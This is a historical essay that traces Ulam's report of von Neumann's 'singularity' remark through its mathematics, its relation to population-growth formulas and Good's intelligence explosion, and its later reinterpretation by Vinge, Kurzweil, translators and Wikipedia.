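Ulam also leaves open who used the word "singularity". He put quotation marks around several of von Neumann's sayings, including the one just before the singularity remark, but not around the remark itself. The phrase "history of the race" appears again 34 pages later, where Ulam summarises von Neumann's opinion of nuclear energy, so at least some of the wording is probably Ulam's. Even the opinion may be partly Ulam's, because he changes from past to present tense, as if he were describing the world in 1958: the conversation "centered" on progress, but progress "gives" a certain appearance. But Ulam mentions in his next paragraph that von Neumann liked to comment on history and society "with a mathematician's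 formulation", and "singularity" would be a good example.

The remark comes in a paragraph about the value of mathematics. Von Neumann feared that people might stop caring about abstract science and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind". One reason for this shift would be a complete change in the way people live.

Ulam doesn't mention thinking or self-reproducing machines here. He discusses computers and automata much later in the obituary and doesn't refer back to this conversation. If the two men had a particular technology in mind, nuclear energy is a better guess. Von Neumann believed it would change society more than any earlier discovery. After the Second World War, he also thought another catastrophe was extremely likely and almost immediate. Ulam was relieved that this forecast was wrong, and suspected that von Neumann took too rational a view of history, perhaps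 because of game theory.

### The draft of December 1957

The archive of the Institute for Advanced Study has an earlier typescript of the obituary and the letters that Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) exchanged about it. Ulam sent the draft to J. Robert Oppenheimer, then the Institute's director, on 30 December 1957. He explained that he had written it in haste and asked what to omit or add. Oppenheimer replied on 9 January that he "would not change a word".

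Ulam kept the singularity sentence, including the term "essential singularity", unchanged from draft to print, although he corrected another mathematical term within a page of it. In the draft he wrote that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts by "a sort of analytic prolongation". In print he changed this to "analytic continuation", the usual English term for extending a function beyond the region where it was first defined.

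The draft shows that Ulam had settled on the phrase within eleven months of von Neumann's death, but not what either man said in the conversation.

### Was "essential" a technical term?

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops being well behaved. At zero, the function 1/x has a kind of singularity called a pole, and e^(1/x), where e is about 2.718, has a kind called an essential singularity.

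| x | 1/x | e^(1/x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | about 22,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 | about 2.7 × 10⁴³ |
| −0.1 | −10 | about 0.000045 |
| −0.01 | −100 | about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

Multiplying a function by a high enough power of x removes a pole at zero. For 1/x, multiplying by x is enough, since the product is 1. No power of x removes the singularity of e^(1/x) at zero.

The two also behave differently near zero. The size of 1/x grows without limit as x approaches zero from either side, while e^(1/x) grows without limit from the right and shrinks towards zero from the left. If x may be a complex number, it can approach zero from many more directions, and e^(1/x) takes every value except zero infinitely often, however close to zero x is kept. For instance, it equals 5 whenever 1/x = ln 5 + 2πik, where k is any whole number and i is the square root of −1. As k grows, these values of x approach zero.

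Taken literally, then, an essential singularity in history would be a date near which nobody could say where things were heading, not even that they were growing. That suits a future beyond anyone's experience. It also suits the metaphor of analytic continuation, because a singularity is the sort of place where extending a function can fail. (A mathematician can often get round the bad point by way of complex numbers, but history has only one line to move along.)

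But Ulam names no quantity that behaves like this, and steady acceleration towards a date looks more like a pole. He also uses "essential" in its everyday sense elsewhere in the obituary, as in the "essential result" of a paper on algebra. The phrase was probably a mathematician's metaphor that either man could have used without thinking about the difference between e^(1/x) and 1/x, so we can't infer from "essential" what shape they expected history to take.

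### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Technology can accelerate for ever without reaching a singularity if it grows exponentially, because exponential growth gives a finite value at every date. In *Defense in Atomic War*, a talk from around 1955, von Neumann said that the capacity of computers had nearly doubled every year since 1945. That is about a thousandfold increase in ten years, and another ten years at that rate would make it a millionfold.

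Hyperbolic growth becomes infinite at a particular date. The exponential function 2^(t/50) and the hyperbolic function 100/(100 − t), where t is the number of years, both start at 1 and reach 2 after fifty years.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 2 |
| 75 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 90 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 99 | 3.9 | 100 |
| 99.9 | 4.0 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 4 | no value |

The exponential quantity doubles every fifty years and takes almost 500 years to reach 1,000. The hyperbolic one takes fifty years to double, then 25, then 12½, and so on. These times add up to 100 years, so it doubles infinitely many times within a century, at the end of which it has a singularity called a pole.

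Two years after Ulam's obituary of von Neumann, the Vienna-born cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot proposed that the human population grows toward infinity at a finite date. In an ordinary exponential model, each person adds the same amount to growth however many people there are. They assumed instead that people who can communicate also cooperate, so a larger population gets better at overcoming the hazards around it. If each person's contribution is proportional to the population N, total growth is proportional to N². The equation is dN/dt = aN², where a is a constant, and its solution, N = 1/(a(t₀ − t)), becomes infinite at the date t₀.

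They fitted a slightly more general formula to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The typical error was about 7%. The famous date, Friday 13 November 2026, came from converting 0.87 of a year into a calendar day, though the stated margin of error was five and a half years either way.

The formula predicted world population well for decades. Umpleby reported in 1987 that population was "still ahead of schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found the same for 1994. According to *End of the world in 2026?*, population fell below the formula's curve around 2000. The formula gives 6.9 billion for that year, but the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. It gives 179 billion for November 2025, when about 8.2 billion people were alive, and the predicted day has now passed.

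Alexander (2019), in *1960*, traces the failure to the 1960s, when population growth began to slow. Until then, more people had produced more inventions, which had in turn supported more people. The slowdown broke that loop, although the population stayed above the curve for another thirty years because it had already been ahead. The formula had to fail eventually, since the Earth can't hold infinitely many people.

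Von Foerster and his colleagues also called their date a "singularity", but in the exact sense of a point where a formula becomes infinite. They started from the study of biological populations, and their work has no known connection to the conversation that Ulam reported.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked under Alan Turing on breaking German codes, published a different idea in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would be an "intelligence explosion" and that human intelligence would fall far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile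 enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

A note by Good, quoted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, dates the talks behind the paper to October 1962 and January 1963, several years after von Neumann's death. Readers who take Ulam's sentence as a prediction of Good's intelligence explosion are adding the machine and Good's explanation of why progress accelerates, neither of which Ulam gives.

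Good's explosion need not be a singularity in the mathematical sense either. Suppose each machine designs a successor twice as capable as itself. If every design takes a year, capability grows exponentially and stays finite. If the first takes a year, the next six months, the next three, and so on, infinitely many generations fit into two years, and the growth is hyperbolic. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress may level off. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of artificial intelligence, later recast Good's idea as a question about such growth rates, in particular how much a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

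Von Neumann's complexity threshold, above which machines could build machines more complex than themselves, is closer to Good's ideas than anything Ulam reports. But von Neumann did not predict that such machines would overtake people.

### What von Neumann wrote himself

Von Neumann's essay *Can we survive technology?* (1955) is a better source for his views on accelerating technology than the obituary. *Fortune* printed it in June 1955 in a series about America in 1980. According to the Free Press, other contributors, including Adlai Stevenson and Earl Warren, looked forward to a "fabulous" future. Von Neumann described a crisis that he expected to get much worse by 1980.

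He argues that because human reactions and habits change little, faster technology has mainly meant doing bigger things in the same time, over a larger area, rather than the same things in less time. From the middle of the eighteenth century, industry, trade and armies had room to spread into new territory, which absorbed much of the strain that new technology created. By the 1950s that room was running out, because technology was starting to affect the Earth as a whole.

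His clearest example is war. By 1940 even the larger countries of western continental Europe were too small to survive a major defeat, and only Russia was big enough. He expected that nuclear weapons would soon make existing nations as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900.

This crisis doesn't require anything to become infinite. Suppose a technology's reach starts at 100 kilometres and doubles every twenty years (the numbers are invented). After about 153 years it reaches 20,000 kilometres, the greatest distance between two places on Earth. Ordinary exponential growth reaches a limit on a definite date because the planet has a fixed size.

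Von Neumann expected the technologies of the coming decades to make the problem worse. Energy might become as free as air. Computers would control factories and help plan economies. People might learn to change the climate deliberately, for instance by spreading dark material on ice to make it absorb more sunlight. He noted that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. Deliberate changes in one region would alter the weather in others, and he foresaw forms of "climatic warfare as yet unimagined".

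He rejected the obvious remedy, a ban on dangerous technologies, and von Neumann gave several reasons:

- The sciences are so intertwined that in the long run only an end to all technical progress would be enough.
- Attempts to keep military science separate from open science succeed for perhaps five years, whereas this separation would have to last.
- Any country that broke the ban would gain a military advantage, so somebody would have to enforce it worldwide. An authority able to do that could exist only if the world had already solved its political problems.
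- A ban would go against the whole spirit of industrial civilisation, and people would accept it only after the disasters it was meant to prevent.

The third is the strongest, but it shows only that a ban would be hard to enforce. A ban might still be useful, since he himself said that a few years' delay can matter in military affairs.

Von Neumann would have preferred to abolish war, but he doubted that the wish for peace would last, since the revulsion after the First World War had faded within twenty years. The remaining options were new political institutions, which he didn't describe, and "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". He wrote that people would need "patience, flexibility, intelligence".

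### Does the essay support Ulam's report?

Von Neumann's 1955 essay agrees with Ulam's account of what they discussed. Von Neumann wrote that technology was still accelerating and would transform political and social life, and that "nobody can say" how the crisis would end or what would follow it. It is easy to believe that he had said something similar to Ulam. Like Ulam's sentence, the essay doesn't mention machines that think for themselves or build copies of themselves. It describes computers as tools for control and planning.

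The essay does not contain the word "singularity", so it doesn't support that part of Ulam's account. It is also not fully independent evidence for the rest, because Ulam had read it before he wrote the obituary, and it may have influenced how he remembered the conversation. In the obituary, he cites the essay only for its ideas about controlling the climate.

The essay is also more hopeful in tone than Ulam's sentence, in which human affairs as we know them cannot continue. Von Neumann writes that existing nations and borders may not last, but his most hopeful answer is that the human species has faced similar tests before and seems able to come through them, "after varying amounts of trouble".

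## How the remark reached readers abroad

Ulam's obituary of von Neumann appeared in English in a mathematical journal in 1958, and mathematicians in Moscow or Warsaw could have read it then. Most other readers abroad first saw the singularity remark much later, quoted in other people's arguments about artificial intelligence.

### The gap before 1993

No Russian, Polish, Hungarian or German translation of the obituary or quotation of the sentence is known from before 1993. This is weak evidence that none exists, because few popular books and magazines of the period are searchable by phrase. The words for "singularity" also make searching harder. Russian mathematicians traditionally call a singularity an *osobaya tochka* ("singular point") or *osobennost*, so a search for the modern *singulyarnost* could miss an early translation. The Polish *osobliwość* also means a curiosity or oddity.

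The likeliest places to find the remark are books about von Neumann's life, such as Yuri Danilov's short biography (Moscow, 1981), the German collection *Leben und Werk von John von Neumann* (Mannheim, 1983) and Ferenc Nagy's volume of documents (Budapest, 1987). Their writers had good reason to use Ulam's obituary. But the obituary is 49 pages long, and before the 1990s the remark in it was not famous enough to stand out.

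Ulam's memoirs appeared in English in 1976, but bibliographies date the Polish translation to 1996 and the Russian one to 2001, so neither translation can have introduced readers to the remark before 1996.

### Two new meanings

The American mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made the sentence widely known with *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He predicted that people would soon create an intelligence greater than their own. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil also quoted the sentence in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Both men used the word "singularity" for something that Ulam had not described.

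| | Ulam, 1958 | Vinge, 1993 | Kurzweil, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cause | Accelerating technology | Superhuman intelligence | Exponential growth of information technology |
| Date | None | Between 2005 and 2030 | About 2045 |
| Effect on people | Human affairs as we know them could not continue | The human era ends, perhaps in extinction | People merge with their machines and live as long as they want |

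Vinge argued that animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, whereas people can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A superhuman intelligence would be faster still, he argued, and could create an even greater intelligence in less time. He thought such an intelligence might come from computers, large networks, close links between computers and their users, or biological changes to the human brain.

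Vinge quoted Ulam to show that a few people in the 1950s had foreseen something like the singularity. He introduced the sentence as Ulam's paraphrase, but then wrote that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity". Ulam's obituary doesn't show whether the word was von Neumann's. Vinge was more careful about the meaning, and thought von Neumann was "still thinking of normal progress". For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, and without it he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

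So Vinge told his readers that he was giving the word a new meaning. He may not have got it from von Neumann. In a magazine article of January 1983 he had already called the coming transition a singularity and compared it to the centre of a black hole. If he read the obituary only after that, he added von Neumann later as a predecessor. His lecture notes, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), are consistent with this but don't prove it. In them he explained the word by analogy with mathematics, where some regularity breaks down, and with physics, where the rules change. He mentioned Ulam separately, among ideas to compare with his own.

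Kurzweil changed the meaning without saying so. He used an ellipsis to cut the words about "changes in the mode of human life", so the quotation mentioned only technology. He then credited von Neumann with two observations, acceleration and singularity. He interpreted the first as exponential growth and the second as the moment when that growth passes "the knee of the curve" and becomes explosive.

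Ulam mentions neither exponential growth nor a knee, and an exponential curve has no knee. On a ten-year chart, a quantity that doubles every year stays below a tenth of its final height until about year 6.7. On a hundred-year chart, it stays below a tenth until about year 96.7. The apparent bend is always a little over three years before the end of the chart, so its position depends on where the chart ends.

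Kurzweil's curve has no singularity in the mathematical sense, because it never becomes infinite. He knew this, and wrote that growth rates would remain finite but would be so extreme that they appeared to tear the fabric of history. He estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

Kurzweil's date for the singularity comes from an argument about the price of computing, and neither the date nor the argument appears in Ulam's sentence. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, one step in the argument is that a thousand dollars will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. The world was already spending more than 10¹¹ dollars a year on computing when Kurzweil wrote. At the new price, each year's spending at that level would buy 10²⁵ calculations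 per second. From this he projected a date when machine intelligence would far exceed that of all living people.

Kurzweil also made the outlook more cheerful. He expected a world "that is still human", in which people have overcome the limits of their bodies and brains. In a later book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, he kept the date of 2045 and explained "singularity" as a metaphor for our present inability to understand such a radical change. He thought people would enhance their minds quickly enough to adapt.

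### The sentence in Czech and Russian

A notice at the top of Vinge's essay lets anyone copy or translate the whole text, as long as the notice stays with it. A slightly different version, Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, may be reproduced for noncommercial purposes.

Jan Kučera translated the essay into Czech as Vinge (1998), *Singularita*, the earliest dated translation found so far. He added notes where the text was out of date. Vinge had written that chess programs could beat almost all human players, and Kučera noted that the "almost" had been unnecessary since 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. He also mistranslated "customs" as import duties in the passage where Vinge argued that laws or customs forbidding thinking machines would not work.

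In Kučera's translation of Ulam's sentence, the acceleration "suggests that" a singularity is approaching, which is a little firmer than Ulam's "gives the appearance". Kučera translated "essential" as *zásadní* ("fundamental"), but the Czech mathematical term for an essential singularity is *podstatná singularita*. A Czech mathematician would therefore be less likely than an English-speaking one to wonder whether Ulam meant the term in its mathematical sense.

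Russian bibliographies list a translation of Vinge's essay in the magazine *Kompyuterra* in 2004. The Moscow publisher AST brought out a book edition in 2019, translated by M. Levin. In Levin's translation, the conversation Ulam described becomes "our conversation", and technology and ways of life "testify to" the approach of a singularity. A reader could easily take this as a conclusion from evidence, but Ulam had described only how things looked. Levin translated "essential" literally instead of using the usual Russian term for an essential singularity, *sushchestvenno osobaya tochka*.

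These changes are small, and both translators kept Vinge's comment that von Neumann seemed to mean normal progress. Czech and Russian readers of the essay itself will find a clear warning against taking the remark as a forecast of superhuman machines. The Russian book also contains Vinge's later essay on what might happen if the Singularity never comes.

Bibliographies list a Chinese translation of Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, from 2011, and Polish, Hungarian and German translations from 2013. Kurzweil quotes von Neumann's singularity remark and interprets it early in the first chapter, so even people who read only the first thirty pages have probably seen both.

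### How the singularity got into *The Computer and the Brain*

In August 2012 Yale University Press published a new edition of von Neumann's *The Computer and the Brain* with a foreword by Kurzweil. The book itself contains no prediction of a singularity. Victor Bakanov's translation school produced a Russian version in 2018, and AST reissued it in 2023 in the same series as Vinge's essays.

In the Russian edition, Kurzweil begins with five ideas that he considers the basis of the information age, and credits von Neumann with three. He writes that in the book von Neumann accepted that brains and computers are built very differently, but treated what the brain does as computation. Kurzweil calls the book extremely farsighted for its time. He then writes that von Neumann anticipated the rapid development of technology and saw its inevitable consequences in "the coming singular transformation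 of human existence".

Kurzweil put this prediction in a paragraph about the book, directly after praising the book's foresight, so most readers would expect to find it a few pages further on, though he doesn't claim that it is in the book. He also presents as inevitable what Ulam reported only as an appearance.

Kurzweil's foreword is unreliable on history in other respects too. For example, he credits Alan Turing, rather than the engineer Tommy Flowers and his team, with designing and building Colossus, the British wartime codebreaking machine.

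AST went further in its description of the book, telling buyers that von Neumann claimed the difference between artificial and human intelligence is minimal and that artificial intelligence can imitate the brain. In fact, von Neumann devoted much of the book to the differences.

The first Russian and Hungarian translations of von Neumann's last book came out in 1960 and 1964, decades before Kurzweil wrote his foreword. A Russian who read it in the 1960s and another who bought it in 2023 could therefore disagree in good faith about whether it has anything to do with the singularity.

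### Hungary and Wikipedia

Hungarian readers got a much more modest version in Ropolyi's preface to the 2023 edition of von Neumann's selected writings. The technological singularity appears there only in a list of fields for which English Wikipedia treats von Neumann as relevant. Ropolyi is repeating an observation by the editors of the journal *Nature Reviews Physics*, who had noticed more than 120 such specialised fields and questions. He doesn't quote Ulam or attribute any prediction to von Neumann.

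Ropolyi attributes von Neumann's reputation as a man of the future to his way of working. Von Neumann thought so quickly that he could consider a problem from many sides almost at once, and his habit of building mathematics from experience helped his results last. The volume also includes a Hungarian translation of von Neumann's 1955 essay "Can We Survive Technology?", where readers can find his views on accelerating technology.

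Ropolyi's mention goes back to English Wikipedia. In January 2013 its article *Technological singularity* attributed Ulam's words directly to von Neumann and placed the conversation in the "mid fifties", though Ulam gave no date. By September 2014 the article credited von Neumann with coining the term and reported that Kurzweil, in the foreword to *The Computer and the Brain*, had cited von Neumann's use of it. A reader could now find what looked like two separate sources for the remark, although both depend on Ulam.

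A March 2026 copy of *Technological singularity* handles the attribution better. It credits Ulam with reporting the discussion and describes von Neumann only as the first person known to have discussed a singularity in technological progress. But the quotation has become less accurate. Inside the quotation marks, "ever accelerating progress" is now "accelerating progress", and "changes in the mode of human life" is now "changes in human life".

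### Russian theories of accelerating history

Kurzweil illustrated his argument with a chart of great events, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. It plots the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event happened, with both scales logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line. If that line has a slope of one, each gap is a fixed fraction of the time left before the date from which the chart counts back, so the gaps shrink to nothing at that date. This is hyperbolic growth, although Kurzweil calls it exponential. Several Russian authors had worked on such curves independently of him.

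The physicist Sergei Kapitsa (1928–2012), known to Soviet viewers as the presenter of a popular science programme, began publishing on world population in the early 1990s. He started from a formula close to von Foerster's, N = C/(T₁ − t), where N is the number of people and t is the year. He cited von Foerster and the German astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner as predecessors. Under this formula the population grows by C/(T₁ − t)² people a year, which becomes infinite at the date T₁. Kapitsa prevented that by adding a constant:

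dN/dt = C / ((T₁ − t)² + τ²)

In 1996 he used C = 1.86 × 10¹¹, T₁ = 2007 and τ = 42 years. The added τ² has little effect far from 2007, so the population follows the old hyperbola. It dominates close to 2007, when growth peaks at C/τ², or about 105 million people a year, and then declines. The population levels off at πC/τ, or about 14 billion.

Kapitsa linked τ to the length of a human generation. He thought growth had depended on people sharing knowledge across the world, and that it had to slow once the time it took the population to change became as short as a generation. His formula did far better than von Foerster's. For 2025 it gives about 8.7 billion people, about half a billion too many. Actual growth peaked earlier and lower than Kapitsa expected, at a little over 90 million a year around 1990.

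All of this can be explained without von Neumann. The formula comes from the study of population. Kapitsa also had a Russian term for the kind of growth von Foerster described, *rezhim s obostreniem* ("blow-up regime"), which the Moscow mathematician Sergei Kurdyumov and his colleagues used in their work on heat and plasma.

Alexander Panov, a physicist at Moscow State University, looked at evolution as a whole. In work published in 2005 he listed some twenty turning points, beginning with the origin of life about four billion years ago and ending with the spread of global information networks around 1991. He found that they roughly fit

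tₙ = t* − T/αⁿ

where tₙ is the date of turning point number n, T is about four billion years and α is about 2.67. Each turning point leaves 2.67 times less time before the final date t* than the one before it. If one happens 1,000 years before t*, the next come about 375, 140, 53 and 20 years before it. Infinitely many would have to fit in before t*, which Panov put at 2004, give or take 15 years. He didn't expect that to happen. He concluded that a pattern which had lasted for four billion years was about to end, and that evolution would have to take a different course.

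Panov built on the work of Kapitsa and of the historian Igor Diakonov, who had noticed that the phases of human history were getting shorter. He compiled his list from palaeontology and history, independently of Kurzweil.

Andrey Korotayev, a Moscow scholar who works on mathematical models of history, reanalysed both lists in 2018. He calculated the number of turning points per year, y, and fitted a curve to each series:

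- Kurzweil's events: y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)^1.003
- Panov's events: y = 1.886 / (2027 − t)^1.01

The second formula gives a rate of about one turning point every 570 years in 1027 and one every 55 years in 1927. Korotayev was struck by how closely both curves resemble von Foerster's population formula, which has an exponent of 0.99 and becomes infinite late in 2026. He disagreed with Kurzweil about what this means. Population growth had already slowed before reaching its singularity, and he expected technological development to do the same. He thought the date marks when acceleration gives way to a long slowdown.

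The agreement between the dates is less impressive than it looks, because the final date in such a fit depends heavily on the last few events. The last two turning points on Panov's list, 1950 and 1991, and his ratio of 2.67 give an end date of about 2016. If the last event had happened in 1981, the end date would be about 2000. Any list that gets denser towards the author's own time will put the singularity in the near future, and people who compile such lists know much more about recent centuries than about remote ones. Kurzweil answered a similar objection by combining fifteen lists from different authors. But those authors lived at about the same time, so they may all have given too much space to the recent past.

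These three authors could not have taken an equation or a list of events from Ulam's sentence. At most they could have taken the word "singularity", and the word's most direct route to Korotayev was through Kurzweil, whose book he discusses and whose events he used. When a text on accelerating history names von Neumann, the author has usually added him to the account as a predecessor.

### The remark in 2025 and 2026

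The most common mistake is to present Ulam's report as von Neumann's own words. Singularity Weblog's *John von Neumann and the Original Vision of the Technological Singularity*, posted in June 2025, says he warned of "a looming event horizon in human history". An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, an image that fits Vinge's 1983 article better than anything in the obituary. The post also connects the remark to current arguments about machines as capable as people.

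*Forbes* included the sentence in a list of quotations about artificial intelligence and dated it to 1958. In *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes*, Smith pointed out that von Neumann had died in 1957 and that the words were Ulam's paraphrase. Smith still reasonably accepted the sentence as the first to use "singularity" in a sense that people only later associated with artificial intelligence.

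Nobody appears to have counted how often Russian, Hungarian, Polish or Chinese authors misquote the remark, and a few English examples are no basis for an estimate. But small alterations can suggest where an author found it, even in translation. If an ellipsis replaces the words about "the mode of human life", the source is probably Kurzweil. If the changes are simply "in human life", the source is probably a recent version of Wikipedia. A date of 1958 next to von Neumann's name suggests a list of quotations. An author who adds that von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress has probably read Vinge.
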